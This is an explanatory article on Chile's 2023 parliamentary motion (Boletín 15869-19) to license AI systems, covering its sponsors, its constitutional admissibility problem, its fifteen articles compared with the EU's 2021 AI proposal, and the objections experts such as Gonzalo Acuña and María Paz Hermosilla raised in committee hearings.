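# Chile's 2023 deputies' motion to regulate artificial intelligence and robotics (Boletín 15869-19)

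## How the motion came to be filed in April 2023

Eight members of Chile's Chamber of Deputies filed Boletín 15869-19, a bill to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics, on 24 April 2023. It would have required anyone developing, selling, distributing or using an AI system in Chile to get a licence from a National Artificial Intelligence Commission. Congress later merged it into a single text with an AI bill that President Gabriel Boric sent to the Chamber in May 2024. In early November 2026 a Senate committee unanimously accepted the idea of legislating, which left the joint bill ready for the Senate floor (CNN Chile, *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*, 2026).

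### Motions, messages and joint bills

A bill reaches the Chilean Congress either as a motion (*moción*), signed by at most ten deputies or five senators, or as a message (*mensaje*) from the President. Under the Constitution, only the President may introduce bills on certain subjects. A motion on any of these subjects is inadmissible, so Congress may not process it. This rule shaped the text of the 2023 motion more than any other.

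The chamber that receives a bill takes it through the "first constitutional stage". A committee studies the bill and reports to the floor, the floor votes on it in general, and members then amend and vote on the articles one by one. Approval in general means only that a majority wants some law on the subject. If the bill passes, the other chamber repeats these steps in the second stage. In the November 2026 vote, early in that second stage, the Senate's Committee on Challenges of the Future, Science, Technology and Innovation (the Senate future committee) accepted the idea of a law and provisionally gave senators and the government until 4 December to propose amendments.

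Every bill has a file number, or *boletín*, whose ending marks its subject, such as 19 for science and technology or 07 for constitutional and justice matters. Congress can merge bills that cover the same subject into one text and call them *refundidos*, translated here as "joint". For instance, Senado de Chile (2026) listed three farming bills about emissions from agricultural machinery as one joint bill with a single article on a floor agenda of September 2026. Merged bills keep their original numbers, so Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025) analyse one AI bill under two numbers, 15.869-19 and 16.821-19, in *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, a legal and technical critique from the Universidad Católica.

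The joint bill has also kept the motion's date and label, which causes confusion. Facultad de Medicina UC's *Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2024), a summary file published by the same university's medical faculty and dated 1 August 2024, carries the title of the government's bill but lists 24 April 2023 as the date of entry, "motion" as the origin and the eight deputies as authors. Press coverage has the same problem. In the newspaper La Tercera, Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (2026) covers government plans to amend a bill first filed in 2023. La Tribuna's *Chile avanza hacia una ley que podría prohibir usos de la inteligencia* (2026) describes the text before the Senate as a parliamentary motion with fines of up to 20,000 UTM (Chile's inflation-indexed monthly unit for taxes and fines). News reports from 2026 about "the motion"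 are therefore a poor guide to what the eight deputies wrote, which included a proposed fine of 200 UTM, doubled in some cases.

### The eight sponsors

Facultad de Medicina UC's *Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial, la robótica y las tecnologías conexas* (2023), a file of 28 June 2023, lists the sponsors with their parties:

- Eric Aedo, Christian Democratic Party
- Tomás Lagomarsino, independent
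- Karen Medina, Party of the People
- Cosme Mellado, Radical Party
- Erika Olivera, independent
- Rubén Darío Oyarzo, Party of the People
- Marisela Santibáñez, Communist Party
- Nelson Venegas, Socialist Party

The Communists, Socialists and Radicals belonged to Boric's governing coalition. The Christian Democrats and the Party of the People, a populist party that had won its first seats in the 2021 election, were outside it. No deputy on the list was identified as a member of the Independent Democratic Union (UDI) or National Renewal, the two older parties of the Chilean right, although the label "independent" does not show on whose electoral list a deputy had run.

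On 15 May 2023, three weeks after the first filing, nine deputies filed another AI motion, Boletín 15935-07, which would amend the Criminal Code to punish the misuse of AI. According to Facultad de Medicina UC's *Modifica el Código Penal para sancionar el mal uso de la inteligencia* (2023), five of the original eight signed it (Aedo, Lagomarsino, Medina, Olivera and Oyarzo), as did Daniel Lilayu of the right-wing UDI. Santibáñez, Venegas and Mellado, the three original sponsors from government parties, did not sign. Signing a motion takes little effort and doesn't predict how a deputy will vote. Still, the signatories of the two motions ranged from the Communist Party to the UDI, which suggests that in the autumn of 2023 the parties had not yet divided over whether Chile should legislate on AI.

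On 26 April 2023, at session 25, the Chamber took formal note of the motion and sent it to its Committee on the Future, Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation (the Chamber science committee). Aedo chaired the committee, and Lagomarsino, Olivera and Oyarzo sat on it, so four of its thirteen members were sponsors of the motion. By late June the committee had issued no report, and the motion was not on the agenda of its coming meetings.

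Lagomarsino, a physician, seems to have been the main author. Lagomarsino and colleagues' *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial, la robótica* (2023), the version that the Chamber stamped on 24 April 2023, refers to the "signing deputies" in the plural, but only his name is printed beneath the articles. This version is the registered text and the one to use for what the deputies proposed.

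### The reasons in the preamble

Fourteen numbered recitals open the registered text. The legal core of the argument is in the third and fourth.

In October 2021 Chile's science ministry presented the country's first National AI Policy, a set of ten-year strategic guidelines. The motion's sponsors called it a great advance with one defect, that it stood outside the legal framework. Such a policy can direct a ministry's money and attention but cannot oblige a company to do anything. The sponsors wanted a statute that would define the terms, govern relations between private parties and give public bodies the power to authorise and inspect those who develop and distribute AI. The OECD's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Systems, robotics and related technologies* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of national AI policies, also gives existing policies' lack of binding force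 as a reason for the motion.

In the same month Chile promulgated Law 21.383, which amended the Constitution to require that scientific and technological development serve people and respect their life and their physical and mental integrity. The amendment also requires legislation to set the conditions for using technology on people, protecting "especially" brain activity and the information that comes from it. The sponsors read this as an instruction to legislate and declared it a guiding principle of their bill. The link is looser than they suggested, because none of the bill's fifteen articles mentions brain activity. The nearest provision bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques to change a person's behaviour in harmful ways.

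The sponsors took their remaining reasons from the news. In January 2023 a Colombian judge decided a constitutional rights case, according to the sponsors, on the basis of answers from ChatGPT. This started a debate in Latin America over whether such rulings are compatible with due process and equality before the law. In March Chile's public prosecution service announced an AI system that would build crime patterns from criminal records. In April a Kuwaiti news outlet broadcast a bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. The prosecutors' system is the strongest example because it involved a Chilean public body and a use of AI that can deprive a person of their liberty. The Kuwaiti example mostly shows that the sponsors were writing quickly, since the broadcast aired in the same month they filed the motion.

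The deputies added that regulation should not unduly obstruct access to the technology or disproportionately raise the cost of bringing AI products to market. They also spoke of creating an "area of digital sovereignty", meaning that the Chilean state should itself debate the ethics of AI and regulate its risks. The preamble closes with Isaac Asimov's remark that science gathers knowledge faster than society gathers wisdom.

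The motion's articles do not address some of its stated aims. In recital 11, the sponsors committed to regulating civil liability and intellectual property, but no article deals with civil liability, and intellectual property appears only in a requirement that officials keep applicants' information confidential. The articles also never mention robotics, although it is in the title.

In Recital 2, the sponsors mistakenly wrote that the European Union, through its Parliament, had adopted its AI law in 2021. They said they had based their own bill on that regulation. In April 2021, the European Commission, the EU's executive, had merely proposed the law, which then went to the Parliament and the Council of member states. The Parliament did not settle its negotiating position until June 2023, some seven weeks after the Chilean deputies filed their motion, and the EU adopted the final law in 2024.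 Facultad de Medicina UC repeated the error in its summary of the motion.

The mistake over dates matters because the deputies were borrowing from a draft that the European institutions were still rewriting. Their definition of an AI system, as software built with one or more techniques from a fixed list, follows the Commission's 2021 proposal. The EU dropped that list before it adopted the law. Some of the differences between the motion and the current EU AI Act therefore come from later changes to the EU text rather than from the sponsors' choices.

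### The admissibility problem

The whole scheme depended on a new public authority, which deputies may not propose in a motion. Under article 65 of the Constitution, only the President can propose laws that create public services or paid public posts, or that set the functions and powers of such bodies.

An earlier draft, Lagomarsino's *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial, la robótica* (2023), did not account for most of this. Its article 5 required the science ministry to create the Commission. The minister would chair it and appoint its members, two each on the recommendation of the Chamber's science committee, the Senate's science committee and the Council of Rectors, which brings together the heads of Chilean universities. Members would receive no pay or other benefit, which seems to have been an attempt to avoid the rule on paid posts. The larger difficulty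 remained, because deputies were still setting up a body inside a ministry and giving the minister new duties.

Before filing, the sponsors removed the provisions on the Commission's membership and its dependence on the ministry. Article 5 of the registered text makes "a National Artificial Intelligence Commission" responsible for certain tasks, but does not specify who creates it, where it sits in the state, who its members are or who appoints them. The five tasks are the same as before, from deciding on licence applications to ruling on serious incidents. The sponsors also deleted a phrase in the preamble that had placed the Commission in the ministry, and added recital 14 to explain that they had left out its membership and dependence on the ministry "to save the admissibility" of the bill. The recital also describes the omitted arrangement, which kept it on record for a government willing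 to take it up.

The cut may not have solved the problem. Article 65 covers the functions and powers of bodies as well as their creation, and the registered text still had the Commission granting and withdrawing licences and keeping a public register, which are hard to see as anything other than the powers of a public authority. On a generous reading, the cut was enough, because the motion created nothing and only described the work of a body that the President might establish. The Chamber let the motion through to committee two days after it was filed, but that did not settle whether the articles could have survived a later constitutional objection.

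Had Congress passed the registered text unchanged, everyone who developed or used AI in Chile would have needed permission from a commission with no members, no budget and no place in the state's legal structure. Only the President could properly provide these, by amending the motion or by sending a bill of his own. Boric's government sent a bill, which began its passage through Congress on 7 May 2024, according to the Corte Suprema's *Informe de proyecto de ley que "Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial"* (2024).

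### Telling the two versions apart

The earlier draft still circulates as if it were the motion, even though the sponsors corrected it, and some published summaries are based on it. Two months after the filing, for example, Facultad de Medicina UC reproduced the old article 5 in full, including its references to the ministry, the unpaid members and the minister as chair, and described the Commission as a ministry body. The short summary in the OECD's entry describes the bill as "creating" a National AI Commission, which fits the earlier draft better than the text the Chamber received.

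Most of the other differences are stylistic, but at least one changes a duty. The earlier draft required people who use AI to make realistic fake images, sound or video to *ensure* that whoever saw the material knew it was artificial. The registered text requires them to take "the necessary measures" to that end. This is a lighter duty, because someone who labels a video properly has complied even if a viewer misses the label.

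The earlier draft has thirteen recitals and the registered text has fourteen, which is the quickest way to tell them apart. Pages of the registered text also carry the Chamber's stamp, dated 24 April 2023 at 17:21. Its article 5 opens with the Commission, while the earlier draft's opens with the ministry.

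## What the fifteen articles would have required

The sponsors borrowed much of their bill from the EU. Whole clauses of the registered text, *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial, la robótica*, match the official Spanish version of the European Commission's draft AI law, *Propuesta de Reglamento del Parlamento Europeo y del Consejo* (2021), word for word. The deputies kept the draft's risk categories and most of its technical requirements, but their motion would have required everyone, including users, to get a licence first. The EU proposal required no approval for most AI systems and let the makers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance.

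### What counts as an AI system

Article 2 defines an AI system as software that someone develops with at least one technique from these groups:

- machine learning, including supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning, and deep learning
- methods based on logic and knowledge, such as expert systems, knowledge bases and inference engines
- statistical methods, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods

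The wording matches Annex I to the EU proposal, as printed in Comisión Europea's *Anexos de la Propuesta de Reglamento del Parlamento Europeo y del Consejo* (2021). The last group covers a lot of ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet that fits a trend line or a delivery company's route planner.

In the EU proposal, the list was only half of the definition. The software also had to be able to produce, for objectives set by people, outputs that influence its surroundings, such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions. The deputies dropped this half. It would not have excluded much, since a route planner also makes recommendations, but without it, whether the law applies depends only on the technique the software uses.

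The preamble promises a single definition of AI that can last over time, a phrase from the European Commission's explanatory memorandum. Article 4 of the EU proposal let the Commission keep its definition current by updating the list of techniques. The motion has no such mechanism, so Congress would have had to pass a new law to change the list.

Article 2 also defines whom the law would bind. A developer is any person or legal entity that develops an AI system, a provider is one that seeks to sell or distribute it, even for free, and a user is one that uses it. Unlike the EU definitions of provider and user, the motion's do not name public authorities and agencies, so it is somewhat unclear whether a ministry would need a licence, although several of the high-risk uses are things only the state does. The deputies also left out the EU exemption for systems with exclusively military purposes.

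### The four banned uses

Article 3 classes four kinds of system as an unacceptable risk, and article 8 forbids the Commission to license them. The first uses subliminal techniques to change a person's behaviour in a way that causes or is likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The second exploits a group's vulnerabilities due to age or disability, with the same result. The third is social scoring, in which public authorities rate people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personality and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. These first three come almost unchanged from the EU proposal.

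The fourth is remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, such as facial recognition in a street. Article 3 allows it where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

- a targeted search for possible crime victims, including missing children
- the prevention of a specific, serious and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack
- the detection, location, identification or prosecution of someone who has committed, or is suspected of committing, an offence in the Criminal Code

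Only Chile's two police forces, the Carabineros and the Policía de Investigaciones, could use these exceptions, and only with a court order.

Here the deputies did rework the European text. The European Commission proposed to ban only live identification, and only for law enforcement. The motion also bans searches of recorded footage, and it binds private companies as well as the police. The EU proposal let police start in urgent cases and seek authorisation afterwards, but the motion has no emergency procedure. Its exception for suspects, however, is much wider. The EU proposal limited the exception to offences on a European list that carried a maximum sentence of at least three years. The motion's exception covers any offence in the Criminal Code, however minor, but leaves out drug trafficking, which Chile punishes under a separate statute.

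### The eleven high-risk uses

Article 4 classes AI systems as high-risk if their intended use is one of the following:

1. remote biometric identification in private spaces, live or from recordings
2. management of water, electricity and gas supplies
3. admission to educational establishments and assessment of students
4. selection and hiring of workers
5. assignment of tasks to workers, and monitoring and assessment of their performance and conduct
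6. assessment of people for public benefits and assistance
7. assessment of creditworthiness
8. response to emergencies and disasters, particularly the dispatch of services such as firefighters and ambulances
9. prediction of whether people will offend or reoffend, and of the risk to potential victims
10. investigation and interpretation, in the context of a trial, of facts that could constitute a crime
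11. management of migration, asylum and border control

Most of this list is a shortened version of Annex III to the EU proposal. Annex III included systems that help a judge to research and interpret facts and law in any kind of case, but the motion's entry 10 covers only possible crimes. The sponsors cited a Colombian judge's use of ChatGPT as a reason to legislate. That judge was deciding a constitutional claim, so an identical case in Chile would have fallen outside the list. The deputies also dropped decisions on promotion and dismissal, and the entry on police use of lie detectors and emotion recognition. The list omits medical software, which the EU proposal covered separately, through existing product-safety laws that the motion doesn't reproduce.

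An open clause at the end of article 4 could have filled these gaps. It classes as high-risk any other system whose risk to health, safety or fundamental rights is at least as severe and as likely as that of the listed uses. The deputies took this test from article 7 of the EU proposal, which used it to limit the European Commission's power to add entries to the EU list. The European Commission could add entries only within eight fixed areas and after weighing published criteria. The motion applies the test directly to every system, so a company whose product is not on the list could not be sure of its category until the Chilean Commission had ruled on its application.

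### How licensing would have worked

Article 6 requires every developer, provider and user to apply to the Commission before starting to develop, sell, distribute or use an AI system in Chile. The application must include the technical documentation the Commission needs to assess the risk. Under article 7, the Commission may test the system by feeding it data and putting it through particular situations, and applicants must give the Commission all the information and help it needs. Participants in the procedure must keep what they learn confidential.

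The Commission has 60 calendar days to approve the application, reject it or make observations. If it makes observations, the applicant has 30 days to answer and the Commission another 30 to decide, so a contested application could take about four months. A successful applicant receives a certificate valid for five years and must then repeat the whole process. A substantial change to the system also requires a new application from the developer, the provider and the user.

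The five-year term and the rule on substantial changes both have European models. But the European Commission defined a substantial modification and, for systems that keep learning after release, exempted changes the provider had planned and documented in advance. The motion does neither, which matters for a technology whose makers update it every few months. It also doesn't provide for appeals against a refusal or say what happens if the Chilean Commission misses a deadline. General administrative law might have filled some of these gaps. The motion has no transitional articles either, so people already using AI would have been without a licence from the day the law took effect.

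All this work would have fallen to a body that the sponsors had left without members or a ministry to keep the bill admissible.

### The nine conditions for high-risk systems

Once the Commission has classed a system as high-risk, article 9 requires the applicant to meet nine conditions before it can receive a licence:

1. a risk management plan that removes or reduces risks through design, and mitigates the rest
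2. a plan for managing input data that looks for biases and gaps and corrects them
3. mechanisms to ensure that input data are relevant to the system's purpose
4. automatic logging of events while the system runs
5. a quality management system that ensures compliance with the law
6. instructions for use, with the provider's contact details, the system's capabilities and limits, the way to carry out human oversight, and the expected lifetime and maintenance
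7. effective human oversight, including a suitable interface and a button to start, interrupt and switch off the system
8. an adequate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity
9. resistance to attempts by outsiders to alter the system's use or operation

These conditions condense several pages of the EU proposal, and the second leaves out the proposal's checks for bias in the data used to train, validate and test a system. It instead requires checks of "input data", which article 2 defines, in the EU's own words, as the data from which a system produces its output, meaning the data that go in while someone is using it. This omission matters because an AI system usually learns its biases earlier, from its training data, which article 9 doesn't mention.

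The motion copied the EU proposal's provision on stopping the system but made it stricter by requiring a button, where the EU text also allowed "a similar procedure".

Article 6 also requires a licence before development begins, but article 9 makes the licence for a high-risk system depend on proof that the system is accurate and secure, and nobody can prove the accuracy of a system that doesn't exist yet. The EU proposal avoided this problem because its requirements had to be met before a system reached the market, when there was something to test. Chile's Commission might have got round it by licensing plans first and products later, but the articles don't provide for two stages.

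### Disclosure, incidents and the public register

Article 10 applies at every level of risk. Developers, providers and users of systems meant to interact with people must make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. Anyone who uses AI to make or alter realistic images, sound or video that could pass as authentic must take the necessary measures to let viewers know.

The European Commission attached exceptions to both duties. People did not have to be told about the use of AI where it was obvious from the context, and the duty to label synthetic media did not apply where freedom of expression, art or science required an exception. The motion has no exceptions, so a film studio would have to label its digital effects if a viewer could mistake them for real.

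Article 11 requires developers, providers and users to report any serious incident or malfunction to the Commission. A serious incident is one that causes or could cause death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The articles do not define a malfunction. After receiving a report, the Commission must inform every developer, provider and user that the system is suspended. It then has 15 calendar days to review the incident and either lift the suspension or withdraw the licences.

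The Commission has no discretion over the suspension. A single report of a minor fault could halt a product nationwide for two weeks, even in a hospital or an electricity network, where suddenly losing a system may be more dangerous than the fault. The EU proposal would have required users who found a serious incident or malfunction to stop using the system themselves and inform the provider or distributor.

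Articles 12 and 13 would have required the Commission to run a filing system for applications and incident reports, and to keep a public register. The register would have listed every application, with its outcome, and every reported incident or malfunction, with the Commission's ruling.

### Fines and prison

Article 14 sets a fine of 200 UTM for breaking any rule in the law. One UTM was worth 71,649 pesos in August 2026, according to *Circular N° 32* (2026) from Chile's tax service, the SII, which makes the fine 14,329,800 pesos. Anyone who fails to report a serious incident or gives inaccurate, incomplete or misleading information faces double the fine, 28,659,600 pesos, and loses their licence.

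The fine is a fixed amount, so a multinational that sold an unlicensed system to millions of people would pay the same as a corner shop that used one. Article 14 also does not specify who would impose the fine, and imposing penalties is not among the Commission's five tasks.

Article 15 imposes a far harsher penalty, *presidio mayor en su grado mínimo* (five years and a day to ten years in prison), on anyone who develops, distributes, sells or uses a system of unacceptable risk. It has no exception for research and no lesser penalty for someone who only operated a system that their employer had bought.

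Loose definitions are dangerous when sentences are this long. Suppose a shopkeeper installs facial recognition to spot known shoplifters. If the shop is a private space, the system is high-risk and the shopkeeper can apply for a licence, but if it is publicly accessible, the shopkeeper has committed a crime with a minimum sentence of five years. Comisión Europea settled the point by defining a publicly accessible space as any physical place open to the public, whatever the conditions of entry, but the deputies did not copy that definition.

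### An example: a firm that wants to screen CVs

Suppose a supermarket chain in Santiago wants to buy a program that ranks CVs for checkout jobs. The program uses machine learning, so it is an AI system under article 2, and its purpose is to select workers, so it is high-risk under entry 4 of article 4. The software company therefore needs licences to develop and sell it, and the chain needs a licence to use it.

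The chain applies on 1 March with technical documentation it had to get from the software company. The Commission tests the program with sample CVs and replies on 30 April, the last day allowed, with two observations: the program has no off button, and the chain has no plan for finding biases in the input data. The chain has until 30 May to answer, and the Commission then has until 29 June to decide, assuming all the time limits run in calendar days.

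As article 9 is worded, the bias plan would have to deal only with the CVs that come in. If the program learned from ten years of hiring decisions by managers who preferred men, the plan would not have to address the bias in those decisions. A careful Commission could still find the problem in its own tests, or refuse the licence because the program was not accurate enough.

The chain gets its certificate, and its application appears in the public register. Article 10 protects people who interact with an AI system, which probably excludes job applicants whose CVs the program ranks in the background. No article gives applicants a right to know about the ranking, to have it explained or to challenge it.

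Eight months later the software company retrains the program. If the change is substantial, both companies must apply again, and the articles do not specify whether the old certificate remains valid in the meantime. If another customer then reports that the new version rejects every CV in a certain file format, the chain must also stop using it for up to 15 days. The chain would have owed 200 UTM if it had started without a licence, and could have owed 400 if it had applied with incomplete documents.

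### What the wording implies for an ordinary chatbot user

A student in Valparaíso who wants to use ChatGPT for help with an essay is also a "user", because article 2 covers any person who uses an AI system. Taken literally, article 6 obliges her to apply to the Commission first, attach the chatbot's technical documentation and wait up to 60 days for an answer. She would also have to report malfunctions and apply again after each substantial update. She would owe a fine of about 14.3 million pesos if she skipped the application. The fine could double if she applied without documents that only the chatbot's maker has, because her information would be incomplete.

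The sponsors almost certainly did not intend to require a licence for personal use of AI, since they undertook in the preamble not to obstruct access to AI unduly. The requirement probably resulted from a change they made to a definition they copied. The European Commission had defined a user as someone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. That definition covers users such as banks and hospitals, and the EU's final law renamed the category "deployer". The deputies removed the exception and then required every user to have a licence.

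The articles seem to require a separate licence for each developer, provider and user of a system. Article 6 begins with "every" developer, provider and user, and article 5 has the Commission decide on applications from all of them. The preamble gives some support to a narrower reading, in which one licence for each system would cover all its users, because it describes a register of authorised *systems*. Even on that reading, every spam filter and phone keyboard in the country would have needed a licence before anyone could lawfully use it.

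The promise not to obstruct access came from Europe. The EU memorandum used nearly the same words to defend a law that imposed only minimum requirements and left most systems alone, but the deputies applied them to a bill that exempted nobody.

### What the title and preamble promised

The EU memorandum suggests why the motion's title and preamble promise rules on robotics, civil liability and intellectual property that its articles lack. In it, the European Commission listed the European Parliament's earlier work on AI, starting with an October 2020 resolution on the ethics of "artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies", a phrase that also appears in the motion's title. The list continues with resolutions on civil liability and intellectual property, then work on AI in criminal law and in the educational, cultural and audiovisual sectors. The motion's eleventh recital names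 the same subjects in the same order.

The Europeans were listing other documents. They left liability to separate initiatives and proposed a new machinery regulation on the same day as the AI law. The deputies seem to have turned the list into aims for their own bill while taking their articles only from the AI proposal, which did not cover those subjects. The motion would have covered a factory robot only through its control software. The articles did slightly more for some of the other aims. Education appears among the high-risk uses, and the check for biased input data is the only provision aimed at algorithmic discrimination.

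## Hearings and objections in the Chamber's science committee

The Chamber science committee received the motion on 26 April 2023 and spent months hearing experts on it. Some of them wanted the Commission to be better equipped, and at least one opposed having it. The committee doesn't appear to have reported or voted on the motion before the government sent its own bill in May 2024.

### The committee and its hearings

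The committee's thirteen members in mid-2023, as listed by Facultad de Medicina UC, covered almost the whole political spectrum. Marta Bravo and Daniel Lilayu of the UDI, Paula Labra of National Renewal and Luis Sánchez of the Republican Party represented the right. The government parties also had four members: the Communists Matías Ramírez and Daniela Serrano, Helia Molina of the Party for Democracy and Gael Yeomans of Social Convergence. Gaspar Rivas of the Party of the People and four of the motion's sponsors held the other five seats. The three sponsors from government parties were not on the committee, so the four who were needed at least three more votes for a majority.

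Aedo, one of the motion's supporters, chaired the committee in mid-2023, and Foro de Gobernanza de Internet's *Encuentro parlamentario* (2024), the programme of a meeting in Santiago, lists him as chair in November 2024. A hostile chair is therefore an unlikely reason for the motion's slow progress.

From June 2023 the committee also had before it the May motion on criminal misuse of AI, Boletín 15935-07, which would add the use of AI to the Criminal Code's articles on fraud. According to Pulso Legislativo FADMED, the medical faculty's legislative bulletin, the Chamber sent the motion to the science committee first and the constitution committee second, and six of the science committee's members had signed it.

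Hearings on the licensing motion were under way by 27 September. In *Proyecto de ley Sistemas de Inteligencia Artificial*, a presentation of 31 May 2024, the science minister said that the committee had heard about 100 experts on the motion over eight months. Amunátegui and colleagues counted more than 35 "actors" for 2023 and 2024 together. An organisation may count as one actor and send several people, which could explain some of the gap, but the minister's number is best treated as approximate. Estimates also vary for the Senate future committee's working groups on AI, which met between September and November 2023. *Regulación de IA en Chile* (Álvarez and Mena, 2024), a study from the Universidad Católica's innovation centre, gives more than 70 participants, the minister more than 100, and Amunátegui and colleagues more than 120.

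The hearings do not seem to have led to a committee report or vote on the motion. At the end of 2023 Congress had five bills with AI in their titles, including this motion, and Álvarez and Mena found that none advanced in the first half of 2024. The other four were much narrower. Three would have amended the Criminal Code, and one would have allowed AI to assess mammograms. According to Amunátegui and colleagues, the motion was still pending in committee when Congress merged it with the government bill, so its fifteen articles seem to have entered the merger as the deputies had filed them.

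### Statistical software and student theses

Gonzalo Acuña, an engineer who has worked on neural networks since the 1990s, gave the committee the most detailed criticism of the motion on 27 September 2023. *Proyecto en trámite sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (Acuña, 2023) draws on conversations with his colleagues in informatics engineering at the University of Santiago. He supported the aim of preventing and punishing harm from AI but thought the deputies had chosen the wrong means.

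He first argued that the definition of an AI system relied on a fixed list of current techniques, which would not keep up with the field, and that the list was so broad it could include software built only with statistical tools. The wording of article 2 supports the second point, since statistical methods alone are enough to bring software under the law. The motion provides for technical change only in article 5, which has the Commission recommend improvements to the rules and write an annual report.

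Alejandro Barros, a consultant who also teaches at the University of Chile, reached a similar view in *Regulando la IA* (Barros, 2023), a set of slides dated October 2023 in which he called article 2 too imprecise to work. He had met this difficulty as an expert witness, when a court asked him whether a device in a picture was a computer. He also cited Chile's 2021 law on "neurorights" as an example of legislators betting on a technology whose development they could not foresee. The motion's sponsors had treated the same reform as an instruction to legislate.

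Acuña's second objection was that any university student's degree project could count as development, because the motion defines a "developer" as anyone who develops an AI system. This is also correct, since the motion requires a licence even for development and exempts neither teaching nor research. A student with one semester for a project could spend the first two months waiting for the Commission, or start without a licence and risk a fine of 200 UTM. Article 15 would make it a crime to build a prototype for recognising faces in the street, even if the prototype never left the laboratory.

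Acuña proposed applying the law only to organisations that put AI systems into productive use. He said that university prototypes run under controlled conditions and that the universities' ethics committees could oversee them if given instructions and funding. This would have brought the motion closer to its European model, in which most duties applied to systems on the market or in service. But it would have left a gap for university trials involving real patients or pupils, whose protection would have depended entirely on the ethics committee.

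### Whether the Commission could cope

Acuña expected the workload to overwhelm the Commission, even if Congress tightened the definition and left universities out. The motion has no estimate of the number of applications, but if only 10,000 organisations applied once a year, the Commission would have to decide about 40 applications each working day. The body described in the sponsors' preamble would have had seven members, including the science minister. Barros also found it striking that the sponsors had not considered the effort needed to run the system.

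Acuña also said that AI companies constantly change their models, data and techniques. He asked whether the Commission would have to approve every modification, possibly every week or month. Article 6 partly addresses this concern, since it requires a new application only for a "substantial" change. A company could fix an ordinary bug without applying. But the motion doesn't define "substantial", and some of his examples, such as new training data or a new technique, can greatly change how a system behaves. A cautious company would apply anyway, and so would its distributors and customers.

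He also criticised the five-year licence, arguing that a system would probably be obsolete by the time it came up for renewal. This complaint is weaker, because five years is only the maximum. A substantial change to the system requires renewal sooner, and a company that has abandoned an obsolete system has nothing to renew. A shorter licence would also have added to the workload he was worried about.

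Acuña also doubted that a Chilean commission could develop the expertise to judge the algorithms in enormous foreign systems. Article 7 partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission feed data into a system and observe the results, which doesn't require a full understanding of the algorithm. A tester can use a few hundred invented CVs to find out whether a hiring program marks women down. This method is much less useful for a general chatbot, because nobody can list all the situations in which people will use it.

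The Commission may have found it harder to get the documents. Barros pointed out that many AI platforms are international and only their use is local, which the sponsors had not taken into account. Article 7 requires developers to give the Commission whatever it needs, but a foreign company that had never applied in Chile would have had little reason to comply. The motion also has no procedure for recognising other countries' approvals, so the Commission would have had to assess each foreign system from scratch.

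### Delay, discretion and small firms

Acuña told the deputies that Chile had few world-class industries, but that its universities trained software engineers who could compete internationally. He feared that start-ups would wait three to six months for permission while foreign rivals took the market, and that some founders would leave the country.

His estimate of the delay is roughly right for a contested application, which could take about four months. He was less accurate about the foreign rivals. Anyone selling or using an AI system in Chile would need a licence, wherever the system comes from, so on paper a foreign company would face the same wait in the Chilean market.

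The motion would put companies developing AI in Chile at a disadvantage. A company in Santiago would need permission to start writing its program, even if it planned to sell only in Peru or Spain. A competitor in Lima could develop and test its product freely and deal with the Commission only when it entered the Chilean market. Limiting the licence to sale and use would have removed most of this disadvantage.

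Acuña thought the burden would be heaviest for small companies with fairly simple AI products, and Barros also expected serious economic harm to small technology firms. Fairly simple products would often fall outside the nine conditions for high-risk systems but would still need licences, and the motion has no shorter procedure or lower fine for small firms.

Barros also warned that the vague wording of article 6 could lead to arbitrary decisions. The Commission may reject any application, but the articles give no grounds for refusal outside the banned and high-risk categories, so a company with a harmless translation program would not know what it had to prove.

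He also called the penalties in articles 14 and 15 disproportionate. This objection is persuasive for the prison sentences in article 15, but less so for the flat fine in article 14.

### Licences before harm or penalties after it

Acuña wanted to abolish the Commission. He argued that Congress should define AI crimes properly and penalise people only after someone had suffered and reported a real harm. He also recommended teaching about AI at every level of education so that people could learn to protect themselves. He wanted a bill that promoted AI for local problems where Chile had an advantage, and thought the deputies had written theirs out of apprehension. Their preamble mentions the benefits of AI, but none of the fifteen articles funds or encourages its development.

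Penalties imposed after harm occurs place no burden on the makers of harmless systems, and a court can examine what a system did instead of guessing what it might do. They work best when the victim can see the harm and trace it to the person responsible.

María Paz Hermosilla, director of GobLab, a public-innovation laboratory at the Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, gave evidence to the committee on 16 October 2023. Hermosilla (2023), in *Uso responsable de inteligencia artificial en Chile*, reported that 80% of the automated systems her laboratory had detected in the Chilean state were opaque. In a breakdown of such systems, 78.3% used personal data and 76.1% were part of an agency's main services. Someone who loses a benefit because of a system they have never heard of is unlikely to report it.

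Hermosilla was more sympathetic to regulation than Acuña. She agreed with the researcher Claudia López that some AI systems systematically harm vulnerable groups, and that an AI commission needed resources and members from several disciplines. She said organisations should identify and reduce risks to people and answer for the effects of the systems they use. She also recommended compulsory measurement of statistical fairness, which compares a system's results for different groups, for any system that affects people. The motion would require only a plan to find bias in input data, and only for high-risk systems.

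Her laboratory had already tried such checks. In a pilot with the Instituto de Previsión Social, which pays public pensions and benefits, it advised on models meant to reduce the number of unclaimed benefits. The team assessed the models' likely impact and measured their fairness. The pilot suggests that a Chilean agency can examine a system before relying on it, although licensing systems across the whole economy would be far harder than checking one project with specialist help.

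Hermosilla wanted tests and reviews in sectors that already had safety regulation, not a licence for every AI system. Her proposal was much narrower than article 6. Amunátegui and colleagues, writing about the joint bill in 2025, also saw a limited place for advance checks. They generally preferred to let courts award damages after harm, and argued that classifying risks beforehand makes innovators bear the consequences of the regulator's uncertainty. But they wanted audits before use for systems the state uses to allocate benefits, because the state is harder to hold liable than a private company.

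There is therefore a good case for prior checks on some of the motion's high-risk uses, such as deciding who receives public assistance. A mistake in these uses can affect thousands of people before anyone notices, and a later payment may not undo the harm. This reasoning gives little support to licensing a spam filter or a student's prototype.

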